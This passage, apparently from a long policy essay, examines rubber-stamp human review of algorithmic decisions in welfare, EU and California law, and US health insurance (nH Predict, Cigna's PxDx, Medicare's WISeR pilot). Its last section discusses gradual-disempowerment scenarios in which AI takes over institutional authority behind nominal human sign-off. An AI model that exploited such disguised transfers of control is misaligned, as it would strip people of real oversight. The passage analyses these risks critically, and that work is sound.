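The agency can tell these possibilities apart by inserting cases with recommendations it knows are wrong and counting how many the reviewers catch. Out of 100 planted errors, the careful team should catch about 80 and the random team about five. The agency has to remove these cases before they affect anybody. The planted errors also have to resemble the machine's real mistakes, because a reviewer who spots an applicant born in 1850 may still miss a misread medical report.

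The agency could also have other staff decide a sample of cases without seeing the machine's answer. Among 300 recommendations that reviewers had approved, these staff should find about three errors if the reviewers had checked carefully, and about 15 if they had reversed recommendations at random. At 20 minutes a case, this takes 100 hours, equal to half of the five reviewers' combined working week. The agency is therefore unlikely to do it often, although it can't know how accurate its machine is without such checks.

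Review time is easier to measure than whether reviewers catch planted errors, but it is weaker evidence, since a reviewer can leave a file open while doing something else. Mitchell and her co-authors suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when cases are more complicated. This monitoring is also surveillance of staff, and managers might use it to punish individual reviewers for a caseload they didn't choose.

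Catching an error is also not enough if the reviewer cannot change the outcome. If supervisors reject most of her reversals, she has little authority, however good her judgment, so the agency should count how many reversals stand. A reviewer may also notice that the machine keeps refusing people who live alone. She can reverse the refusals she sees, but somebody else has to retrain or stop the system. For this reason, Gaube and colleagues separate oversight of individual outputs from oversight of how the whole system performs over time.

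A reviewer could make her judgment more independent by recording her own decision before the machine's answer appears. This prevents anchoring and shows how often the two differ. She could also regularly decide some cases without the machine to keep up her skills. Both measures take time, so they conflict with a target of 2,000 cases a week. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence suggesting that users may dislike systems designed to make them rely on AI less.

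### When quick approval is reasonable

Someone could reply that a reviewer who quickly approves a reliable machine's answers is being sensible, since few people check a calculator by hand. Gaube and her co-authors likewise say that good oversight can include trusting a system that works well, because human intervention has its own risks.

The earlier figures support this reply if the machine is accurate enough. Suppose it gets only 50 of the 10,000 cases wrong. The same careful reviewers would correct 40 of those errors but also reverse about 100 correct answers. The agency would end up with about 110 wrong decisions instead of 50.

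For these reviewers, the break-even point comes when the errors they correct equal the errors they create. If e is the machine's error rate:

0.80 × e = 0.01 × (1 − e), so e ≈ 1.2%

When the machine is wrong in fewer than 1.2% of cases, careful review adds more mistakes than it removes. This treats all mistakes as equally serious, which may be wrong. If reviewers check only refusals, any mistakes they add will give help to people who do not qualify. Wasting money this way is much less serious than leaving a disabled man in bed all day, so reviewing refusals could still be worthwhile.

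The reply also works only if the agency knows how reliable its machine is. The reviewers' approvals cannot show this, because a reviewer who approves everything would make any machine look perfect. A machine that is accurate on average can also do poorly for a small group, such as applicants with a rare disease, and its accuracy may fall when the agency changes its forms.

A reliable system can also weaken the skills of the people who are supposed to notice when it fails. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation. The more work a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, but the operator still has to take over in the hardest situations. The World Economic Forum article gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI and gradually loses the judgment that came from drafting contracts.

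People may adapt to AI as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and her co-authors reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often partway through a long plan. This is a fair answer about agents, but a single recommendation to grant or refuse home care is more like a search result, so reviewers with enough time might learn fairly well when to distrust it.

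Even if the machine is very reliable, the agency is not justified in telling applicants that a person decided their cases. It could instead let the machine decide the easy cases, say so publicly, check samples of the decisions and offer a proper appeal.

### What the law requires

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply when a contract requires such a decision, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able to express her point of view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

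The word "solely" in the rule appears to leave a large gap. Wilson and colleagues think the vast majority of AI systems probably fall outside the rule because a human is involved somewhere. However, regulators have said a token review is not enough. According to the World Economic Forum article, the reviewer must have authority to overrule the decision and the knowledge to weigh the relevant data.

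The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, narrowed the gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court called OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its methods, but withheld the details of the calculation as a trade secret. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions.

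The court ruled that calculating the score could itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. A German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. If the law treated the score only as preparation for the bank's decision, people would lose their protection, because SCHUFA would not have to explain the bank's decision and the bank could not explain how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

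The ruling matters for nominal review because the court considered what determined the outcome rather than who formally made the decision. By that reasoning, the home-care machine, whose recommendations reviewers accept in 95% of cases, might also count as the decision-maker. But the case concerned a score that one company supplied to another, and the court did not have to decide whether the same reasoning applies when a single agency runs the machine and employs the reviewer.

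Like the override rate, the court's approach does not show why banks follow a score in almost all cases. Their staff might never question it, or they might check it carefully and nearly always find it right. This may not matter much in law, because if Article 22 applies, the company needs a legal basis for the automated decision and has to provide safeguards, which are useful even when the score is accurate.

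Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include some used in employment, education and credit. The people overseeing a system must be able to interpret and override its output and to stop the system, and they must stay aware of their tendency to defer to it. These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed them until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, the National Law Review reports. Leaseurope, a trade association, gives 2 August 2028 as the date for systems built into products.

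Article 14 comes closer than Article 22 to describing effective authority. But it does not set a minimum review time, so an agency could provide an override button and still leave its staff too little time to use it.

California has chosen a different approach for workers. On 30 September 2026 its governor signed a law, effective 1 July 2027, that forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system when they discipline or fire somebody. If an employer relies "primarily" on such a system, a human reviewer must corroborate the decision. The employer cannot use the system's output if the reviewer does not corroborate the decision or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer must also tell the worker in writing that it relied primarily on the system and that a human reviewed the decision. The text of the law is in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026).

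According to an analysis by the California Legislature, a stricter earlier draft of the law required a human to conduct "an independent investigation" whenever a system's output merely assisted the decision. The final law lets the reviewer use the same data that produced the output. Suppose a system flags a warehouse worker who scanned too few parcels because his scanner was broken. A manager could look up the scans, see that there were too few, and count this as corroboration. A good manager would talk to the worker or his supervisor, but the law only mentions witness interviews as one source of evidence and does not require them.

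### Whether these laws invite a token human

A rule that applies only to solely automated decisions gives organisations a reason to add a human as cheaply as possible. Five reviewers cost much less than 84, and both arrangements formally put a person in charge. Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms and public policy whom Wilson and colleagues quote, argues that policies requiring human oversight create a loophole that lets government agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid accountability for the harm. If there were no reviewer to reassure people, an agency might have to prove that its algorithm worked before using it.

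This is a serious objection, but it is strongest against laws that cover only decisions based "solely" on automation. In SCHUFA, the court looked beyond who formally made the decision, and California's law also regulates decisions that rely primarily on a machine. Once there is proof that an employer used such a system to discipline a worker, the employer has to show either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules on corroboration and notice. This helps workers, who rarely have access to the employer's records. But an employer can try to meet this burden with the sort of signed form that nominal review produces. The law also does not define "primarily relies", as National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* points out.

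The penalty gives employers some reason to do more than sign, though perhaps not enough. If a real investigation takes three hours of a manager's time at $60 an hour, it costs $180, while the civil penalty is $500 per violation. For an employer who considers only this penalty, investigating saves money if the chance of having to pay it is above 36%. Violations could cost much more if the state's Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor sues, since either can seek punitive damages and legal fees.

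Repealing the bans would not obviously help. A token reviewer gives the applicant a named person to contact, and she may catch a glaring mistake. Giving an existing reviewer more time is also easier than restoring the job after an agency has abolished it. But these benefits are small if everyone else stops checking because she has signed.

None of these three laws requires planted errors or a minimum time for each case. A legislature could instead test what the human accomplishes by requiring agencies to publish their average review time and the share of planted errors their reviewers catch. The home-care agency would then have to publish the figure of 72 seconds, hire more reviewers, or admit that the machine was making most of its decisions.

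## Algorithms in insurance decisions about medical care

American health insurers use software to help decide which care they will pay for, and some patients allege that doctors are signing refusals that the software has effectively made. Insurers usually explain a refusal by saying that the care is not medically necessary. There is no rationing if the care would not have helped the patient, but if the real reason is cost, the explanation hides rationing, much as "not suitable for dialysis" did in Britain. The patient gets the same letter in either case, and the insurer holds most of the records that could show the real reason.

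### What nH Predict predicts

Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance plans that provide Medicare benefits. When an old woman with a broken hip leaves hospital, her plan may pay for a stay in a skilled nursing facility, but only while she needs daily nursing or therapy that she can't practically get elsewhere. Someone has to decide when she no longer qualifies. A company called naviHealth has managed these decisions for UnitedHealthcare, the insurance arm of UnitedHealth Group, since July 2019. UnitedHealth Group bought naviHealth in 2020.

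naviHealth uses an algorithm called nH Predict. In a court filing, UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the company says that the tool draws on past patients to estimate how long someone will stay, how much function she will regain, what help she will need at home and how likely she is to go back to hospital. Care coordinators, who are mostly nurses and therapists, use these estimates to plan for her discharge, for example by ordering safety equipment. They also use them to help set the dates on which they will review whether she still qualifies.

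A coordinator can approve more days but cannot refuse them. Doubtful cases go to a medical director, who is a physician. naviHealth has about 122 medical directors and about 1,500 coordinators working on continuing stays. UnitedHealth Group says that only medical directors refuse coverage, that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient, and that they do not rely on nH Predict.

Even if all of this is true, the tool could still shorten stays. Suppose two women are recovering equally well, but the algorithm predicts 16 days for one and 24 for the other because the second lives alone. If the reviews follow the predictions, the first woman's case may reach a doctor a week earlier. The doctor might judge the case honestly without seeing the prediction, but the woman would still have to prove her need sooner. UnitedHealth says coordinators set the review dates using their own clinical judgment,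 so the prediction's effect depends on how often they depart from it.

They may have had a reason not to. In November 2023 the health news site STAT reported that naviHealth had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the algorithm's prediction, after an earlier target of 3%. On a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. Nobody can time a discharge that precisely, so the target only makes sense as an average over many patients. A coordinator who let one patient stay four days longer than predicted would need other patients to leave a combined four days early. She could not refuse coverage herself, but she could refer more cases to the doctors. STAT based its report on internal documents and interviews with former employees, and no court has made a finding about the target.

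### The lawsuit and the 90% figure

Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota the same month. The case is named after Gene Lokken, who was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to the complaint, his plan stopped paying after less than three weeks of physical therapy, and his family then paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died the following year. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors to refuse care, and that it disciplined employees who departed from the predictions.

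The complaint also alleges that the algorithm has an error rate of 90%, and many news reports have repeated this. The figure is the share of *appealed* refusals that the insurer or a federal administrative judge later reversed. The complaint says that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Out of 10,000 refusals, that would mean:

10,000 × 0.002 = 20 appeals

20 × 0.90 = 18 reversals

People appealed 20 of the 10,000 refusals and won 18 of those appeals. Nobody knows how many of the other 9,980 refusals were wrong. People probably appeal when they have a strong case, which would make the error rate for all refusals lower than 90%. But many people with strong cases are too ill to appeal or don't know that they can.

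High reversal rates are also normal in Medicare Advantage. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that in 2023 patients and doctors appealed about 12% of refused requests for prior authorisation (the insurer's approval before treatment) and won about 82% of those appeals at least in part. Most of these insurers' refusals had nothing to do with nH Predict. The 90% figure is therefore evidence that refusals are often wrong when somebody checks them, but not that an algorithm caused the mistakes.

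An October 2024 report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations provides better evidence of a change. It found that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for care after hospital rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. However, these rates include requests for rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals, where naviHealth says it does not use nH Predict. The rise may therefore be due as much to naviHealth's staff and policies as to its software.

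### What the court has decided

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides the state laws they relied on. He allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied contractual duty of good faith to continue. UnitedHealthcare's own plan documents had told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, and the court must decide whether the company kept that promise. In June 2025 the judge confirmed that the contract claims cover only breaches of those documents.

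The case therefore depends on whether human review was nominal, and the court can resolve it without deciding whether any patient needed more care. The ruling also has the awkward implication that an insurer might not have faced this claim if it had promised its members nothing about who makes the decisions.

UnitedHealth wanted the parties to begin by exchanging evidence only on whether nH Predict had replaced doctors. The court refused, and on 9 March 2026 it ordered the company to hand over much more. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), the plaintiffs get:

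- policies and training materials on nursing facility claims from 2017 onwards, so that they can compare practice before and after the tool arrived
- documents on the tool's goals and expected benefits, and on whether its designers meant it to supplant doctors' decisions
- records of the savings UnitedHealth expected on care after hospital
- performance reviews, pay and disciplinary records for the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about this care
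- documents from the company's internal AI Review Board about nH Predict

UnitedHealth does not have to produce the tool's source code, data or rules, or information about its overall profits. The court also refused the request for the company's internal investigations into its use of algorithms.

The order allows the plaintiffs to look for evidence but does not find that the allegations are true. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota expressly deferred the question of whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions. The judge had also not yet certified the case as a class action, so the named patients had only proposed to represent everyone in their position.

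### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

UnitedHealth's critics have to infer how closely its doctors look at each case. In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published an actual figure for another insurer, Cigna. They reported that its doctors had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each:

300,000 requests × 1.2 seconds = 360,000 seconds = 100 hours

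Cigna's PxDx system compares the procedure on a claim with a list of diagnoses for which the company accepts it. When the two do not match, the claim goes to a doctor, who can sign off on a batch of claims without opening the patients' files. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that signing off on 50 claims at a time took about ten seconds. One of the patients, himself a doctor, got a bill of about $350 for a vitamin D test and eventually won his appeal.

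Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx uses simple sorting, with no artificial intelligence, and helps doctors get paid faster for routine procedures. It also said that the review happens after treatment, so it cannot deny anyone care.

The last point is true of a test the patient has already had, but a patient who gets an unexpected bill may well turn down the next test. The reply about artificial intelligence is also fair, but it does not help Cigna much because, if the reporting is right, a list of codes and a button were enough to make review nominal.

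Cigna could more plausibly argue that a doctor has nothing to add when a claim breaks a rule, since nobody needs medical training to see that two codes don't match. But then it should tell patients that software refused the claim under a fixed rule, and let them challenge the rule, because a doctor's signature suggests that somebody considered whether this patient was an exception. Patients in California sued Cigna over PxDx in July 2023, and their claims, like those in the Lokken case, are allegations.

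### Medicare's own experiment

Original Medicare, which the federal government runs directly, has traditionally required prior authorisation much less often than private plans. On 1 January 2026, the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began a six-year pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR. It operates in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and a different technology company reviews requests in each state.

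WISeR began with 13 kinds of service, including steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulator implants, knee arthroscopy for arthritis and skin substitutes for wounds. It excludes emergency and inpatient-only services. A doctor can ask for approval beforehand, or treat the patient and have the company review the claim before Medicare pays.

CMS has a reasonable case for looking at these services. Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* reports KFF's finding that average spending on a skin substitute rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024. Some doctors also perform procedures that don't help their patients, and a useless implant can cause bleeding or infection. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, the pilot applies existing coverage rules, approves straightforward requests quickly and penalises companies for wrong refusals.

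Software may approve a request by itself, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. This puts human review where a mistake would hurt patients most. CMS also lets doctors resubmit a refused request as often as they like, discuss it with another clinician, and appeal if Medicare later refuses the claim.

KFF expected the pilot's initial financial effect to be fairly modest. The services in the pilot accounted for $12.3 billion of Medicare spending nationwide in 2024, or 5.3% of spending under Part B, which covers outpatient care. The pilot covers only six states. Skin substitutes made up 83% of the $12.3 billion, and CMS excludes them in states without a local coverage rule for them.

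### Paying companies to refuse

The companies' only payment is a share of the money their reviews save. *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, published by HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that campaigns against the pilot, puts the share at up to 25%. It also quotes a warning by CMS's actuary that the companies have "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

CMS replies that it audits decisions, pays inaccurate companies less and can remove the worst ones. But according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that obtained the payment rules, low quality scores cut payments by only 5 to 10%.

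Suppose one company refuses $10 million of care, all of it correctly, and keeps 25%. It earns $2.5 million. A careless company refuses the same care plus $2 million that patients were entitled to, and gets the maximum penalty:

$12 million × 25% × 90% = $2.7 million

The careless company earns $200,000 more. It would lose this advantage if appeals reversed about 44% of its wrong refusals, because CMS does not pay for refusals reversed on appeal. The company also has to process resubmitted requests at its own expense, and it might lose the contract. The incentive to be careless therefore depends on how many patients give up and how strictly CMS enforces its rules.

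In Calabresi and Bobbitt's terms, this payment formula resembles a first-order decision. It affects how many injections Medicare will pay for, without fixing the number or referring to any patient. A clinician then refuses particular injections one at a time, under her own name.

### Refusals and delays so far

EFF sued CMS in March 2026 to find out how the companies' systems work. Its *Complaint* (2026) argued that the public could not tell whether the pilot had meaningful safeguards against bias and wrongful refusals. In September, EFF released about 1,000 pages of records. According to EFF, the records show that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix Health, refused more than it approved. Virtix handles requests in Washington state, where HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New Report* gives an approval rate of 47% for one contractor.

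CMS had promised answers within 72 hours, but one answer took 83 days. Medical staff in Ohio described patients crying in pain while they waited. HEALTH CARE un-covered reported that Michael Edgerly, a Vietnam veteran in Washington who could not walk, waited three weeks for a decision, was refused, and then waited another four weeks for approval.

Algorithms caused only part of this. CMS launched the pilot six months after announcing it. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the company responsible for Ohio, warned that its software was unfinished and that it would automatically approve every request until the software was ready. A delay can still keep a patient from treatment as effectively as a refusal, and, as with a waiting list, the patient has no decision to appeal.

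Figures for Texas are harder to interpret. AASM, the American Academy of Sleep Medicine, reports a *Washington Post* analysis that EFF cited in its lawsuit. The company there at first approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after human review. So about 58% of the requests that did not pass the first time passed later:

(84 − 62) ÷ (100 − 62) ≈ 0.58

The later approvals would be a good sign that clinicians have real authority if clinicians were overruling the software, but they may have come after doctors sent in better paperwork. The first figure may also already include human decisions, because CMS says that a clinician reviews every refusal before it goes out. In its lawsuit, EFF also compares these rates with an average of 92% in Medicare Advantage, but the comparison is weak because CMS deliberately chose services that doctors tend to overuse.

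Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett published the best estimate of the pilot's effect in a research letter in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in October 2026, comparing the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that steroid injections into the spine fell by 15.0% relative to other states, and the other targeted services by 19.5%. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that they found no significant change in services outside the pilot, which makes it more likely that the pilot caused the fall.

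Neprash said they could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The refusal figures won't settle this either, because some of the fall in care may come from doctors who stopped requesting approval. A doctor who expects a long wait may suggest painkillers instead, leaving the insurer with no request to refuse.

### Attempts to stop the pilot

In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, ruled in *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2026) on whether the notice that created WISeR came under the Congressional Review Act. This law requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect. Drudge Retort's *Trump Admin Using AI to Deny Medical Care for Seniors*, which reproduces part of an Ars Technica article, reports that the office found officials had not followed the proper procedure. The finding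 concerns how CMS set up the pilot, not the quality of any medical decision.

Senate Democrats tried to end the pilot that summer but lost a party-line vote. In September, Republicans on a House committee voted down a request for more documents.

EFF published over 800 more pages of records in October. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) uses them to argue for stronger legal limits on automated government decisions. According to TechTarget, the records show that CMS had demanded explanations or improvement plans from at least four of the six companies within three months. CMS's published description of the program says that licensed clinicians determine every recommendation not to pay, but EFF questions whether they have enough time and authority to overrule the software. CMS had not responded to the new records when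 The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026) compared the two positions.

In November 2026 the pilot was still running, and CMS planned to add services to it. A planning document from June 2025 had listed cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possibilities. CMS also plans to exempt doctors whose requests it nearly always approves.

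### Laws that reserve refusals for doctors

Several states have responded to these cases by requiring a doctor to make the decision. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to decide that care is not medically necessary. An insurer may use an algorithm to help, but the algorithm must account for the patient's own history and circumstances and may not rely solely on group data. An insurer that ended a patient's stay only because similar patients had gone home by then could violate this rule.

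A 2025 Texas law bars insurers' reviewers from letting an automated system make a refusal "wholly or partly". Arizona's HB 2175, in effect since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each refusal on medical grounds and use independent judgment. The Arizona law comes closer to requiring that the reviewer have effective authority, but neither law sets a minimum time for a review. A doctor who signs 50 refusals in ten seconds may be breaking both laws, though a regulator would need the insurer's records to prove it.

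These state laws also don't cover many patients. Federal law largely exempts employers that pay for their workers' care themselves, and most Americans with insurance through a job are in such plans. The state laws don't govern Medicare either, because it is a federal programme. A 50-year-old woman in Phoenix with a state-regulated insurer has a legal right to a doctor's independent judgment, but her mother, who is on Original Medicare and needs a back injection, has to rely on CMS's contract with the company that reviews the request.

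CMS said in February 2024 that Medicare Advantage insurers may use an algorithm to predict a patient's length of stay, but may not end her care based on that prediction alone. As with the European rule on "solely" automated decisions, a doctor's signature may be enough to show that the insurer did not rely on the prediction alone.

### Which facts are public

Concealment would be easier to establish if the public knew how long reviewers spend on each case, how often they overrule the software and what their employers reward.

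| | Cigna's PxDx | nH Predict | WISeR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per review | 1.2 seconds on average, as reported from internal documents | Not public | Not in EFF's accounts of the records |
| How often reviewers overrule the software | Not public | Not public | Unclear from the Texas figures |
| Refusals reversed on appeal | No overall rate public | Over 90% of those appealed, as alleged | No overall rate public |
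| Targets and incentives | Not public | 1% target, as reported; staff records go to the plaintiffs | Payment formula public, targets for reviewers not |

The Lokken plaintiffs may soon be able to estimate how long medical directors spent on each refusal. UnitedHealth Group has agreed to tell the plaintiffs how many notices it sent telling patients that their coverage would end. Dividing the directors' working hours by that number would give the maximum average time per refusal. A maximum of five minutes would be damaging, but one of two hours would prove little, because the doctors also spend time on cases they approve.

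Refusals could cluster around the predicted discharge date even if doctors ignore the tool, as UnitedHealth says they do, because an accurate tool predicts when patients will be ready to leave. A fairer test than looking for such a cluster would compare similar patients from before and after July 2019, or patients in the same condition for whom the tool gave different predictions. If the company is right, patients in the second comparison should get similar decisions on any given day of their stay. The order gives the plaintiffs policies from both periods, but these tests also require patients' records.

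WISeR's contracts are public because freedom of information law applies to CMS. Because that law doesn't cover private insurers, the Lokken plaintiffs had to sue to see naviHealth's records. Courts often let companies keep such documents confidential, so the public may never read them.

Some of the evidence may not exist. Knight writes in *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down* that most insurers can produce a log entry showing that someone looked at a decision, but far fewer can reconstruct the data, rules and recommendation that the reviewer saw. Her article presents the views of CureIS Healthcare, a software company with an interest in the problem, and cites no survey to support the claim. If she is right, a court could order an insurer to hand over all its records and still not learn whether the reviewing doctor had reason to disagree with the recommendation.

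## Whether human authority could pass to AI without an open decision

If an insurer cannot reconstruct what its doctor saw, it also cannot show whether the doctor or the software made the decision. Courts, benefit offices and armies could end up in the same position. People would then have lost authority over important decisions although no legislature had voted for this and no official had announced it. The history of rationing suggests an argument for how it could happen:

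1. Many people hold human authority over some decisions to be beyond trade.
2. They would resist an institution that openly exchanged this authority for speed or money.
3. Institutions are under pressure to make the exchange.
4. Institutions have ways of disguising it.
5. So authority can pass to AI while its outward form remains.

Writers on AI assert the premises about pressure and disguise. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions face growing pressure to hand work over to AI, and Wilson and colleagues, among others, describe human approval that only looks like control. The premises about sacred authority and resistance are inferences from how people react to taboo trade-offs over lives. The idea that disguise prevents the resistance is also an inference, drawn from cases such as British dialysis.

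The conclusion that authority *can* pass to AI without an open decision is weaker than it looks. Authority could pass just as easily if nobody cared who decided, and then no institution would need to disguise the change. The claim worth testing is the stronger one, that disguise lets AI take over decisions people would have refused to give it openly. The premises about taboo matter for that claim.

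### How institutions stop needing people

Kulveit and his co-authors describe gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over institutions as AI replaces them in many small steps. Institutions serve people partly because people control them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people to work, pay taxes and carry out orders, so they cannot neglect people for long. AI can remove this need one job at a time.

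Suppose the home-care agency once employed 84 reviewers, enough to read every application properly. A manager who wanted to refuse everybody living with a relative would have needed most of them to go along with it. Some would have objected, one might have called a newspaper, and a strike would have stopped the agency's work. Now that a machine and five hurried approvers do the reviewing, a technician can change the rule in an afternoon. The applicants still have their votes and their right of appeal, but they are no longer protected by a large staff who could refuse to apply a rule they thought was wrong.

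The same thing can happen to a whole country. Suppose a government raises 60% of its revenue by taxing wages, which gives it a strong reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and employed. Companies then replace half of all paid work with AI, and the government makes up the loss by taxing the companies, so wages now supply only 30% of its revenue. Elections go on as usual, but a minister choosing between annoying voters and annoying the companies' owners has more to fear from the owners than before.

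Kulveit and colleagues expect losses in the economy, culture and politics to reinforce each other. For example, people who earn less have less influence over policy, and so find it harder to protect what they still earn. This could follow from "the natural evolution of current trends and incentives", without a hostile AI or a sudden breakthrough. People might still hold sovereignty in name afterwards.

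Kulveit and colleagues think resistance would fail because people lose the power to resist, whereas in the numbered argument it fails because people don't notice there is anything to resist. Even citizens who understood the process perfectly might be unable to stop it if they had waited too long. If both explanations are right, disguise does the most damage early, when people could still act on what they discovered.

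### Jedlička's reply, and a more detailed pathway

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that society would resist such a gradual transfer of authority. He criticises the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one by Kasirzadeh, in which smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. In both scenarios, every feedback loop makes matters worse. Neither includes people noticing the trend, organising against it and slowing it down, as they have often done with other technologies.

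Jedlička also argues that people respond to what they think is happening, which may differ from what is actually happening. A sound bank can fail because its customers believe it is failing and withdraw their money. Similarly, the expectation of very powerful AI could cause upheaval before such AI exists. He calls this kind of upheaval a "social singularity".

If Jedlička is right, the premise about resistance is stronger, and a smooth transfer of authority is less likely. But his mechanism depends on people having something to interpret. Bank customers start a run when they hear a rumour, whereas an applicant whose letter carries an official's signature has no sign that an AI made the decision. Disguise could therefore delay the reaction he expects, and perhaps make it more violent when it comes. He calls his historical analogies mainly heuristic, and the forces he lists include attachment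 to AI and lock-in, which could help the transfer. He gives good reasons to expect a less smooth transfer, but doesn't show that people would keep their authority.

Jedlička's criticism is also a little harsh on *Gradual Disempowerment*, which calls for regulation, international coordination and deliberate efforts to strengthen human influence. The paper evidently accepts that people can push back, but it treats this as something somebody has to organise, while Jedlička expects much of it to happen anyway.

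*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents the idea as a chain of events in which AI becomes capable, companies use it widely, people lose their jobs, and eventually they cannot afford what they need to live. The paper classifies the risk as unintentional and caused by many agents, with no single defining event. Laying out the steps makes the scenario easier to analyse, but it is a poor example of concealment because people know when they have lost their jobs. The loss of authority is much harder to detect in statistics when a reviewer keeps her job and title but an AI makes her decisions.

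### Taboo or just a cost

Someone who sees the loss of human authority as a drawback to weigh against benefits will accept it once the machine is good enough or cheap enough, but someone who holds that authority sacred will refuse however well the machine performs, and may be more offended if the offer includes money.

In the largest survey to separate these attitudes, Simon Friis and James Riley asked 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations, with each person rating a sample. *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that people supported automating 30% of the occupations with today's AI, and 58% when they imagined an AI that did the job better than a person and cost less. Most of the resistance therefore seems to have been about performance.

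Search Engine Journal reports that people had strong moral objections to AI doing about 12% of the 940 occupations, or roughly 113, however good the AI. They were ambivalent about another 42%. The 12% include clergy, childcare workers and athletes, which fits poorly with the premise about authority, because people who object to robot athletes are not defending human control over an important decision. The jobs that people protect mostly involve care, personal contact or performing in front of others, while clerks' jobs are among those they would readily automate. A home-care officer's job combines care and clerical work, since she decides whether a disabled man gets help but does it by processing forms.

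There are some signs that people are concerned about AI making decisions as such. The survey found "moral friction zones", where AI could do the work but people reject it. Examples include fraud examiners as well as school psychologists. In *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025), people rated AI hiring decisions without human review less acceptable (2.73) than cars with no human on board (3.43) or replacing a worker because an AI is more efficient (3.68).

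War is the most obvious place to look for a taboo. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States. Respondents judged six military uses of AI, ranging from satellite image analysis to a system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. The fully autonomous system was the least popular in every country. The survey also measured principled opposition, for instance by asking whether machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. People with stronger principled opposition were more likely to reject the fully autonomous system, but this opposition was only weakly related to attitudes to the other uses. The best predictor of overall support was whether people thought AI was good for society.

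So there probably is a taboo, but it is narrow. People found two of the other uses, an AI that identifies targets for future air strikes and an AI that suggests attacks during combat, more appropriate than the fully autonomous system. An officer who approves such suggestions faster than he can check them has given the AI much of the authority that people say it must never have, even though the public would see a human making the decision.

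Chan and Kurtis (2026), in *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, registered a more direct test in which about 1,500 American adults choose between the present human system and an AI one. Some participants consider AI judges and others consider autonomous weapons. The experimenters raise the AI's advantage in steps from 1% to 100%, separately for performance, equal treatment and cost, and count the people who refuse every offer. They also plan to compare the share who refuse any cost saving with the share who refuse any improvement in performance or equal treatment. If many people would accept an AI judge to get fairer sentences but never to save money, then money would be what makes the exchange taboo, as it was for Robert and the liver.

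In half the versions, a human authorises each of the AI's decisions or can override them. The experiment could also test the disguise by adding a version in which participants learn that the human has about a minute per case. If this made no difference to them, it would mean that people care more about having a human there than about what the human does.

### Resistance, pressure and disguise

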